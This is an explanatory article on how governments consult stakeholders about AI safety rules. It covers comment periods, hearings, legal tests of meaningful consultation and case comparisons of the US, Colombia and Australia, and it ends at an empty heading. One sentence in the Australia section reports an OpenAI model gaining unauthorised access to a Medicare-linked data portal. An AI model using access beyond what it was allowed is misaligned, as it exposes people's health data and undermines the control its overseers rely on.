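# Consulting stakeholders on AI safety rules: comment periods, hearings and the use made of the input

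## What a consultation on AI safety rules is and how it runs

In a consultation, a body that will make a decision first asks other people for their views, but keeps the decision for itself. Consultations on AI safety concern rules that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as a duty to report accidents or to test a system before release. Government departments, regulators, parliaments, standards bodies and the United Nations hold these consultations. They ask stakeholders, meaning anyone whom a rule would affect or who has relevant knowledge, including AI developers, businesses that use AI, academic researchers, campaign groups and members of the public.

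A consultation can gather information for the decision-maker or let participants deliberate, which means reflecting on one another's positions and perhaps changing their own. Balla and Dudley (2014) draw this distinction in *Stakeholder Participation and Regulatory Policymaking in the United States*, a report for the OECD on rulemaking in general. They found that American regulators give outsiders many chances to supply information and few to deliberate. Many AI consultations also mainly gather information, through a document, an address to write to and a deadline.

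### One consultation, step by step

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices) to report serious incidents to national authorities. What counts as serious needs explaining, and the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance.

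A consultation starts from a question or a draft. Here the European Commission wrote a draft covering which events count as serious, who has to do what, and how the reporting duty fits with those in other EU laws. It also drafted a template for the incident report. The next step is a public notice of what is open for comment and how to respond. In its notice *AI Act: Commission issues draft guidance* (26 September 2025), the Commission asked for general feedback and, in particular, for examples of overlap with other reporting regimes. The request for examples was sensible because a company whose AI system leaks personal data may already owe a report to another authority, and companies know such cases better than officials do.

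The comment period is the time between publication and the deadline for written answers. In this case it lasted six weeks, ending on 7 November 2025, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Some bodies also hold a meeting before the deadline so that people can question the drafters before submitting written comments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which produces technical standards and voluntary guidance, scheduled a workshop on its draft on AI and cybersecurity for 14 January 2026 and set a comment deadline of 30 January (Covington, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

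After the deadline, someone has to read all the submissions and reduce them to a list of distinct points that a drafter can act on. This is called synthesis, and outsiders sometimes do it too. After NIST asked for views on the security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), from the research group Technology Policy Institute, summarized the most frequent requests in the filings as seven points. They include an identity and limited credentials for each agent, permissions no wider than the task needs, and monitoring with a way to roll back what an agent has done. The number of people who repeat a request is no evidence that the request is right.

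The body may then publish a response document describing what people said, what the body accepted or refused, and why. It publishes the final text last. For the incident guidance, the Commission planned to publish a final version after the consultation period ended. An outsider can check whether a comment changed anything by comparing the draft, the response document and the final text, but can only guess from the final text alone.

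### Who consults

Another regulator will soon have work similar to the Commission's in the incident case. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the authority to make rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department's consultation on "buy now, pay later" loans, though on a very different subject, gives some idea of how it may proceed. It issued a request for information in July 2025, a draft for early comment in February 2026 and a formal proposal on 15 July 2026, about a year after the first request, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). It is unclear whether the frontier AI office would take as long.

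Legislatures mostly consult through committees. On 18 November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which draws on witnesses and written evidence and identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The same day, the committee invited evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to help bring about an international convention on AI safety. This kind of consultation is indirect, because a select committee makes recommendations and the government decides whether to adopt them.

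NIST, a US standards body, opened comments on 24 November 2026 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, announced the consultation. The comment period lasts 90 days, with a deadline of 22 February 2027 on NIST's list.

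Consultation at the United Nations has so far shaped the agenda for discussing AI governance more than any rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Before the meeting, the organisers invited governments, companies, academics and civil society to submit views on its themes and structure. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has one section for all the submissions and another for "insights" from them. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new co-chairs to use the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI to guide the consultations for that session.

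### The main forms

Consultations differ mainly in how far the rule has been drafted and in who may respond. A request for information comes before any draft exists. Canada's government opened such a consultation in July 2026, with a survey and a discussion paper on AI transparency. According to BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?* (2026), its topics included tracking serious AI incidents and autonomous agents, and it stayed open until 23 September. At this stage respondents can still influence which problem the government takes up, but they have no draft wording to correct.

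Comments get narrower once a draft exists. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote to the Commission about a draft regulation on how the EU will conduct enforcement cases. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported the rules on access to case files and on limitation periods, and asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment over time limits. Commenters can also submit evidence at this stage. Researchers at Princeton University used the comment period for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on standard tests of language models, to present their own recent findings on how reliable AI agents are (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

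The Commission is taking written comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template that some users of high-risk AI systems will have to fill in when they assess the effects on fundamental rights. It also asked such users to volunteer to test the template (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A targeted consultation is open only to invited or selected stakeholders, but the label is used inconsistently, so the entry conditions are a better guide than the title to who can take part. Although the Commission presented its consultation on incident guidance as public, the questionnaire was titled *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*. From 19 May to 23 June 2026, the Commission ran another targeted consultation, on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. According to humanxai's *The Commission's High-Risk AI Guidelines*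 (2026), participants had to register, and only answers sent through the official questionnaire would count towards the summary report.

Some forms of consultation bring people closer to the drafters. When a code is drafted jointly, stakeholders work through successive drafts with its writers, as happened with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots). At a hearing, people speak to the deciding body, on or off the record, and its members can ask follow-up questions. For a citizens' panel, organisers pick people by lot so that the group mirrors a population. The panel's members learn about a question, discuss it and report.

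### Notice-and-comment in the United States

Much of what researchers know about consultation comes from one American procedure, notice-and-comment, which rests on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. As Balla and Dudley describe it, a federal agency proposing a regulation must generally publish a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. The agency must then accept comments from stakeholders and respond to the issues they raise. An agency with only early ideas can publish an advance notice, and if questions remain after the comment period, it can publish a supplemental one. While the White House reviews a regulation, its officials also meet members of the public on request.

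The exemptions from notice and comment are wide. An agency may skip both steps if it finds "good cause" that they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs and an agency's internal organisation. According to Balla and Dudley's figures, now twelve years old, agencies issued a third to a half of all regulatory actions without a prior proposal, but fewer than a fifth of the economically significant ones.

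Two faster procedures still allow comment. An interim final rule, used for instance after a hurricane or a terrorist attack, takes effect at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. An agency uses a direct final rule when it expects no controversy. If it receives even one adverse comment, it must withdraw the rule and start the ordinary procedure. An interim final rule is tempting for a fast-moving technology, but commenters are then arguing against a rule already in force.

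NIST's AI drafts describe voluntary practices, not regulations. NIST publishes the drafts and takes comments on them, as a regulator does, but it has no regulator's legal duty to answer those comments.

### Lobbying, polling, negotiation and shared power

A consultation differs from lobbying in that the body making the decision starts it, rather than someone who wants something from that body. It also differs from an opinion poll, which needs a representative sample to measure how many people in a population hold a view. A consultation takes whoever answers, so the share of respondents in favour of a rule is a poor guide to public opinion. This is also true of Canada's survey, despite its name. Respondents can't withhold agreement as the parties to a negotiation can, so the consulting body can hear everyone out and then do something else.

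Shared decision-making goes further than consultation and gives stakeholders binding power. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, says that policy frameworks often confuse this with gathering input for other people's decisions. It cites a review of 80 projects that involved communities in AI, the vast majority of which only consulted them, and only on narrow details. Those projects designed AI systems and did not write rules, but a government can cause the same confusion when it announces that it has "engaged stakeholders".

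In a borderline case from October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic submitted its own draft of a safety law to American lawmakers. The draft would let the government block the launch of a model that posed a risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). After the draft leaked, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This was lobbying, although the objections and promised revision resemble a consultation, because the objections followed a leak rather than an invitation and Anthropic has no power to enact the result. It would become consultation only if legislators took up the text and asked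 others about it.

### Why AI safety is a hard subject to consult on

AI technology changes while a consultation runs. NIST's 60-day comment period on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI, opened on 7 August 2026. By NIST's dates, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so a commenter who tested Z.ai's newest model on opening day would have been describing a superseded one a week later. Finished rules also become outdated. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Making finished rules easy to reopen might help more with this problem than shortening the comment period, which would do little.

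A few developers hold much of the evidence. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says this does not guarantee it access to new models or disclosure of incidents. Uuk notes that even the Commission, which has a law to rely on, had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. In an ordinary comment period, the best-informed respondents are therefore often the companies that the rule would bind, and other respondents can seldom check those companies' claims.

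The people affected are many and unorganised. Almost anyone could suffer from a serious AI accident, but few have a large enough stake to justify spending a week on a technical draft. A large developer can pay staff to do it. Canada's survey was open to every citizen and permanent resident, which removed a formal barrier but did not reduce the work of writing a useful answer. The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum is a partial remedy. In November 2026, its members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views.

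Some of the relevant facts are trade secrets or dangerous to publish. In its call for comments on TEVV-Athlon, NIST (2026) warned that comments should not contain proprietary information, that it may release them, and that freedom-of-information law covers them. Developers may therefore leave out their strongest evidence. A study of exactly where a model helps someone make a pathogen supports the case for a rule, but publishing it could also help someone make one. Governments withhold information too. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small US division that assesses the safety of new AI products had stopped publishing its research, which leaves commenters with less evidence to use.

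### Time, format and synthesis

Anyone who designs a consultation must choose how much time to allow, what format to use, and how to synthesize the input, and each choice limits the others. If a law fixes the date of the final text, giving commenters more time leaves less time to read their comments. A questionnaire is quick to sort but can miss issues the drafters did not think to ask about. Free-form letters catch more of these issues but take far longer to read. At a hearing, speakers can answer follow-up questions immediately, but there are only a handful of them, and someone must still turn the transcript into points for a drafter.

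How widely a body can consult also depends on how many responses it can read. Canada's government said it might use AI to process the answers to its survey, which makes an open invitation more manageable, but the summary may not be faithful. When a developer shares sensitive test results in a closed meeting, the body can use them in the rule but cannot publish them in full in its response document, so other commenters have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

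## What makes a consultation meaningful

Governments often promise "meaningful" consultation, and people who lose the argument often complain that they didn't get it, but neither side usually says how to judge whether a consultation was meaningful. One test is how the body ran the consultation, and another is whether the final text changed. The same consultation can pass one test and fail the other, so it helps to apply them separately.

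### The Gunning principles

English judges have a compact test of process. It comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council ex p Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, in which the barrister Stephen Sedley proposed four requirements. The Court of Appeal later adopted them and the Supreme Court approved them in 2014. In the summary in Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a public body must:

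- consult at a "formative stage", early enough for the answers to influence the outcome
- give enough reasons for its proposal that people can consider it intelligently and respond
- allow adequate time for them to do so
- take the results conscientiously into account in its final decision

A body can prefer one option and still be at a formative stage. As Purchase explains in a commentary on the 2014 judgment, it may consult on that option alone, but it will often have to tell people about the ones it rejected. In that case, the London borough of Haringey had asked residents about reducing council tax support, and presented the cut as the inevitable result of less money from central government. According to the Legal Action Group's case summary, it could instead have raised council tax, cut services or drawn on its reserves. The Supreme Court ruled the consultation unlawful. An AI regulator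 would make the same mistake if it proposed that companies report only incidents with ten or more deaths, and didn't mention that it had considered a threshold of one. Most respondents would then comment on the proposal's wording rather than the threshold.

These principles have legal force even when a body consults voluntarily. A breach usually makes the consultation unlawful, and a court can quash the decision that followed, as the Legal Action Group explains in its guide to this area of law. However, English common law has no general duty to consult. Lewis (2023), in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations*, lists the exceptions: a statute requires consultation, the body has promised to consult or has consistently done so before, or failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

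The principles may also not cover the earliest stage of policymaking. Before publishing a national disability strategy, the UK government surveyed disabled people. The High Court found that the survey gave them too little information to respond properly, and declared the strategy unlawful. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), holding that the Gunning principles didn't apply to the survey, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). In a later case, the government argued that one question in a consultation document only gathered information for future policy. The court considered the substance of the question rather than the document's label, HSF Kramer (2024) reports.

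Governments often start work on AI policy with a request for information. Officials are probably most open to other views at that point, but an English court might not apply the principles because there is no proposal yet.

The Consultation Institute notes that Sedley never promoted his four principles as definitive. At least as worded, the principles do not cover who hears about the consultation. A body could publish a clear draft, wait three months and read every answer carefully, and still hear only from people whose job is to follow its website.

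### The American test

American courts require agencies that make regulations to give people a "meaningful opportunity" to comment. The federal appeals court in Washington used this phrase in *Rural Cellular Association v. FCC* (2009), but it had been defining the requirement since the 1970s. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), it objected to an agency relying on critical data that only the agency had seen. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), it held that a chance to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to the significant points. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so the agency must seek comments again if readers of the proposal could not have foreseen the changes. Courts have also ruled on how long the comment period must be.

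The duty to respond is the most useful difference from English law, because it lets an American judge, or anyone else, look for the agency's reply to a particular objection. An English judge often has to work out from internal papers whether officials considered the responses conscientiously. Replying takes time, however, since the replies to comments on a contested rule can run to hundreds of pages.

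### Ladders and legitimacy

Planners and political scientists have tended to ask how much power the public gets. The best-known scheme is the ladder in Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American urban programmes. Its eight rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism, because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views.

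The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public participation exercises, has a Spectrum of Public Participation with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each level comes with a promise to the public. At the "consult" level, the organiser promises to listen and to report back on how the input influenced the decision. At "involve", it promises that people's concerns will directly shape the options. At "empower", it promises to carry out whatever the public decides.

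Neither scheme distinguishes good consultations from bad ones, because both define consultation as leaving the decision with the body. A higher level isn't always better. In a public vote on which dangerous biology questions a model may answer, people would have to decide without seeing the most important test results. The levels are more useful for checking whether a body is honest, since one that has only planned to consult shouldn't promise to collaborate. Most of the 80 AI projects mentioned earlier went no further than "consult", but that alone doesn't show whether they consulted well.

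Political scientists also distinguish several kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which a decision has when it reflects what people want, from output legitimacy, which it has when it solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open, accountable and inclusive the decision-making process is. The Gunning principles mostly concern throughput legitimacy. The Supreme Court's reasons for requiring fair consultation are broader. According to a legal argument published by ALBA, an association of administrative lawyers, the court said that consultation improves decisions, spares the people affected a sense of injustice and serves a democratic purpose.

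### Two imaginary agencies

Suppose an agency publishes a draft rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It explains its reasons, allows two months for comments and reads all 400 it receives. Companies want a week and campaigners want 24 hours, but nobody offers evidence beyond what the drafters had already considered. The agency rightly keeps the 72-hour deadline.

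This consultation shouldn't be judged a failure because the rule's text didn't change, since changing it would have made the rule worse. But from outside, an agency that considered the comments and kept its rule looks exactly like one that deleted them unread. Published reasons that address the arguments people actually made help distinguish the two, though they are imperfect evidence because a good lawyer can write reasons for a decision that was never in doubt. The reasons would be more convincing if the agency had said at the start what would change its mind, such as data showing that reports made within three days are usually wrong.

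Suppose another agency meets three large developers and rewrites half its draft on their advice. The changes may be good, since these firms could be the only ones who know how a company detects an incident. But nobody with a reason to contradict them got the chance, so the agency cannot tell which changes correct the draft and which merely favour the firms. In AI safety, this case is more realistic than the first because developers hold the evidence.

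So a changed text is neither necessary nor sufficient. A better definition is that a consultation is meaningful if:

- the body has not yet settled the points it asks about
- respondents get the draft, the reasons for it and the main options the body rejected
- they have time to use this material
- people whom the rule would affect, or who may have contrary evidence, hear about the consultation and can take part
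- the body considers the main points and publishes its reasons for accepting or refusing them

All five conditions concern the consultation process rather than its effect. The requirement of an unsettled question comes close to being about effect, because some possible answer must have been able to change the text. An actual change is an effect, but it is also evidence about the process. If an agency has consulted twenty times and never changed anything of substance, it had probably made up its mind before consulting.

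### Three AI consultations compared

The most direct study of whether governments listen to the public on AI is by Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*. They chose the United States, Colombia and Australia, partly because all three publish the comments they receive. In each country they listed everyone who had responded, grouped the respondents by how they described themselves, and asked five questions:

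- How and when did the government engage with citizens?
- What material did it provide to prepare them?
- Did it try to make sure that a broad cross-section of people knew about the consultation and could comment?
- Who took part?
- Did the government show that it had used the feedback?

They then placed each country on the IAP2 spectrum, with two extra steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". All three countries reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive".

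The table gives the basic facts. It uses official figures for the United States and Australia where they exist, and Aaronson and Moreno's figures for Colombia.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | National roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Discussion paper on safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
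| Written responses | 332 | 73 | 510 |
| Meetings | Two public events | None found | One town hall, eleven roundtables |
| Result | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 |

Some of these details differ from those in Aaronson and Moreno's study. They counted 326 American comments, but the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, counted 332 (NTIA, 2024). They date the American notice to 20 February, but the *Federal Register* (2024) published it on the 26th, leaving exactly 30 days for comments. They describe the Australian consultation as lasting eight weeks, which was roughly the original plan, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) moved the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, making it about nine. These differences don't affect their argument much.

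Colombia did worst, clearly failing on time and probably on openness too. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted about the consultation on X on 1 February, five days before the deadline, and published the final roadmap six days after the deadline. That was long enough to read the 73 forms, but hardly long enough to rethink a national roadmap if one of them had been persuasive. When Aaronson and Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final text kept the draft's structure and content and didn't highlight any changes. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders, so the main choices may well have been settled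 before the public saw the draft.

### Were the governments really unresponsive?

The verdict on the American consultation is too harsh. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes commenters by name throughout its notes, although Aaronson's earlier paper on this one consultation, *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), stated that the report contained no details about the public response. One note cites seventeen commenters, including Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, on whether to judge open models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and existing technology. Another gives conflicting estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, and includes Meta's objection that no general estimate is possible. NTIA wrote that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback".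 Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had commented, agreed that the comments had informed the analysis, though it also liked the conclusion.

Aaronson still has a point. A quotation in a note shows that someone read the comment, but not that it influenced the report, because NTIA may have held the same view already. The report has no chapter that lists the main requests and explains which ones NTIA refused. Although about three quarters of the comments came from individuals, the seventeen commenters cited in the note on marginal risk are organisations and academic researchers. NTIA had no legal duty to do more, because it was writing a report, not a regulation.

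Australia is the harder case for Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that no government "really took the comments they received and changed policies", because much of the evidence against it is in their own paper. They describe how the Australian government "mapped public concerns to actionable measures" and took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

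The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) links several measures to public input. Many submissions had asked for an expert advisory body, so the government set up a temporary one and said it might consider a permanent one later. Businesses had complained that the competing AI principles were hard to navigate, so the government asked its National AI Centre to turn them into a single voluntary safety standard. In response to calls for stronger protection, it promised to consult again on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, covering testing, transparency and accountability. The response also reports disagreement fairly, noting that industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

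The Australian government seems to have been responsive in the ordinary sense of the word. It had asked open questions in a discussion paper, so there was no draft policy for the comments to change. It was weaker on giving reasons. It didn't choose between amending existing laws and passing a new one, and it didn't explain why the advisory body should be temporary. Its commitments were also mostly promises to do more work, which are easy to make.

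In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which it had developed with the temporary expert group. It received over 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails, a decision that *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called "a major reversal". The government also abandoned the permanent advisory body that month, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

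However, the reversal was also a response to consultation. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that the government, on its consultation page, credited feedback on the guardrails with helping to form the new plan. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that industry had warned in its feedback of harm to productivity and innovation. A government that hears conflicting demands will let someone down whatever it does, so calling it responsive means little without saying to whom. Published reasons are most valuable when demands conflict.

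On 10 November 2026, the prime minister reversed course and announced mandatory safeguards. They include independent evaluation of frontier models, rapid reporting of incidents and a regulator with significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Submissions in 2023 had also asked for external testing, but the announcement came with the results of a review that the government had ordered after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The policy is therefore hard to credit to a consultation held three years earlier. Scoring Australia by the consultation's effect would have given different results in January 2024, December 2025 and November 2026, while scoring it by process would have given the same result each time.

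### Is a small or lopsided response a failure?

Aaronson and Moreno criticize all three governments because less than one percent of the population responded. This is a strange standard, since one percent of Australians is more than a quarter of a million people. At ten minutes per submission, one official would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them all, and most would repeat earlier points. A consultation that gathers information needs to receive every relevant point at least once, and 73 good answers might be enough for that.

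Who responds matters more than how many respond. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 responses came from academia and only three from civil society organisations. In the American case, Aaronson found that most of the identifiable respondents had a direct stake in the question, and that very few were consumers. Most of them seemed to support open models, with some worries about the risks, but their comments would have misled an official who used them to gauge public opinion. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, which Aaronson also cites, only 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47% opposed it.

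The American consultation wasn't a poll, so this doesn't make it a failure, but it would be one if people with something different to contribute never heard about it or couldn't manage the form. There is some evidence of both. NTIA's notice had 52 sub-questions under nine headings, and most respondents answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno found little outreach beyond the official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Australia tried harder, drawing 345 people to its virtual town hall and just over 200 to its roundtables. It may also have been lucky in its timing, since an inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, reported while the consultation was open.

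Low expectations may keep some people from taking part. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across member countries, only 32% of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The figure measures what people expect, not what governments do. It also concerns adoption, so even the scrupulous agency that kept its 72 hours would have disappointed the people it consulted. Aaronson and Moreno recommend wider publicity, better background material, regular town halls and visible responses to comments, which they expect to build trust. They may be right, but they didn't measure trust before or after any of the three consultations.

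## How long a comment period should be

The consultations in Colombia, the United States and Australia were open for between just over a week and about nine weeks. There is no agreed formula for setting the length. Nearly everything researchers and judges have concluded about the right length concerns rulemaking in general, mostly in the United States. The AI consultations of 2025 and 2026 provide more examples of comment periods but few findings about how long they should be.

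### Minimums in law and official advice

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute behind notice-and-comment, sets no length for comment periods. It requires agencies to give people an opportunity to comment, which lawyers take to mean a reasonable time for the rule in question. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne, 2025), a law review article, traces the numbers that presidents, agencies and courts have since supplied. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 gave 60 days as the usual minimum, and President Obama repeated the figure in 2011, but neither order made it a legal requirement. In 2019 the Supreme Court referred in passing to an "APA minimum" of 30 days, but the only 30-day period in that part of the Act is between the publication of a final rule and the day it takes effect.

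The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a study of comment periods from Steven Balla, co-author of the OECD report on American rulemaking. Balla's *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (2011) advised against any required minimum because it would sometimes keep a consultation open longer than necessary. ACUS's *Rulemaking Comments* (2011) nevertheless recommends at least 60 days for "significant" rules and at least 30 for others, and encourages agencies to explain any shorter period. A rule can count as significant if it has a large economic effect or raises novel legal or policy issues, so almost any binding federal rule on AI safety would fall under the 60-day recommendation.

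Agencies also have their own norms. According to Layne, the Department of Transportation generally allows 60 days, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allows at least 30, and much longer for highly technical matters. In its guidance, the Office of the Federal Register mentions periods of 180 days or more for complex rules.

The European Commission's standard period for a public consultation questionnaire is 12 weeks. Its policy paper *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (28 April 2026) lets officials cut this by up to six weeks if they also consult on the same initiative in another way. In the same paper, the Commission promises not to count the main holiday periods whenever possible, which would lengthen some consultations.

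Periods are shorter for delegated and implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The Commission usually takes four weeks of feedback on these drafts, according to EPHA (2025), an alliance of public health groups. Some of the AI Act's detailed rules are acts of this kind, including the regulation on enforcement cases that the Future of Life Institute commented on. Targeted consultations had no guideline on length in 2022, as the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) complained in a letter to the Commission. One consultation it cited ran from 21 December to 14 January.

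The British government's 2008 code of practice set a normal minimum of 12 weeks. In 2012 the Consultation Principles replaced this with a proportionate length of time, which can be a few weeks for a narrow question. The Gunning requirement of adequate time still applies, so a department that allows too little can lose in court. But respondents who want more time can no longer cite the 12-week minimum and have to argue from the circumstances.

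### What agencies allow in practice

Balla read 1,298 notices and proposed rules that appeared in the US *Federal Register* on twelve days of 2010. Of these, 703 gave a comment period, with a mean length of 39 days and a median of 32. About a third allowed roughly 30 days, about a fifth allowed 60, and about a tenth allowed two weeks or less. Only twenty allowed 90 days or longer.

The sample mixes proposed regulations with other notices, many of them minor, so the median isn't a good guide to the comment periods for major regulations. *Brief Report on Economically Significant Rules and the Duration of Comment Periods* (Balla 2011), a follow-up published the next month, split the sample by importance. Comment periods averaged 45.1 days for economically significant actions, about two weeks short of the president's 60 days, and 38.7 days for the rest. The sample held only a few economically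 significant actions, and Balla called the comparison "severely limited". The figures also predate ACUS's advice and are now sixteen years old.

An agency can set a very short comment period in good faith. An official at the Department of Transportation told Balla that agencies often do so when they have good cause to skip comments but want to give people a chance to register a fundamental objection. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed two weeks for an economically significant proposal on oil spills, but the proposal only postponed a compliance date, and people had already had chances to comment.

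Recent AI consultations vary about as much:

| Consultation | Opened | Deadline | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: call for evidence on the "digital omnibus", including changes to the AI Act | 16 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 28 days |
| EU: draft guidance on reporting serious incidents | 26 September 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 42 days |
| NIST: preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity | 16 December 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 45 days |
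| EU: draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 19 May 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 35 days |
| Canada: survey and discussion paper on AI transparency | July 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| NIST: TEVV-Athlon evaluation framework | 7 August 2026 | early October 2026 | 60 days |
| NIST: draft on measuring uplift | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 | 90 days |

The longest comment period in the table is for a voluntary document about measurement, and the shortest came before a change to binding law, so the lengths do not match the stakes.

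### The case for short periods

Some drafts of AI rules go out of date, as the example of Z.ai's two models showed. This is one argument for short comment periods, but shortening them removes very little of the problem. Suppose a regulator needs a year to get from first draft to final rule, including 60 days for comments. If it allows only 30 days, the text will be eleven months old on publication instead of twelve.

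How quickly a draft becomes outdated also depends on its content. A list of approved benchmarks may need replacing within months, while a duty to report deaths within 72 hours could stay sensible for decades. If the facts change during the process, an agency can publish a supplemental notice and take comments again. Balla and ACUS both recommend this when a rulemaking record is outdated, and Balla lists changes in technology among the causes. A second round of comments also takes time, but only for the drafts that need it.

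Another argument is that the comment period takes up a large share of the whole process, which is true of quick processes. Australia's 2023 consultation was open for 64 of the 230 days (28%) between its discussion paper and the government's interim response. The American consultation on open models took up about a fifth of the time between the notice and the report. The share would be larger for a regulator that wrote and revised its drafts faster.

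While a consultation is open, officials can sort early comments, hold meetings and work on the sections that nobody disputes, so a 60-day comment period may delay the project by less than 60 days.

The most important claim is that the later weeks of a consultation add little information, and there is hardly any evidence for or against it. Balla interviewed fifteen rulemaking experts, who commonly said that comment periods can run longer than an agency needs to get useful input. They were giving their impressions, and Balla didn't compare early comments with late ones. He recommended that agencies record online the date each comment arrived, which would make such a comparison easier.

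Filing dates don't reliably show how much time people needed to comment, because people tend to file close to the deadline, whenever it is. A comment that arrives on day 59 might have been ready on day 25 if the deadline had been earlier. A better test would be to look at consultations that officials extended at the last minute and check whether the comments filed in the extra weeks made any new points. If they rarely did, the case for 30 days would be much stronger than it is now.

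### Does a longer period delay the rule?

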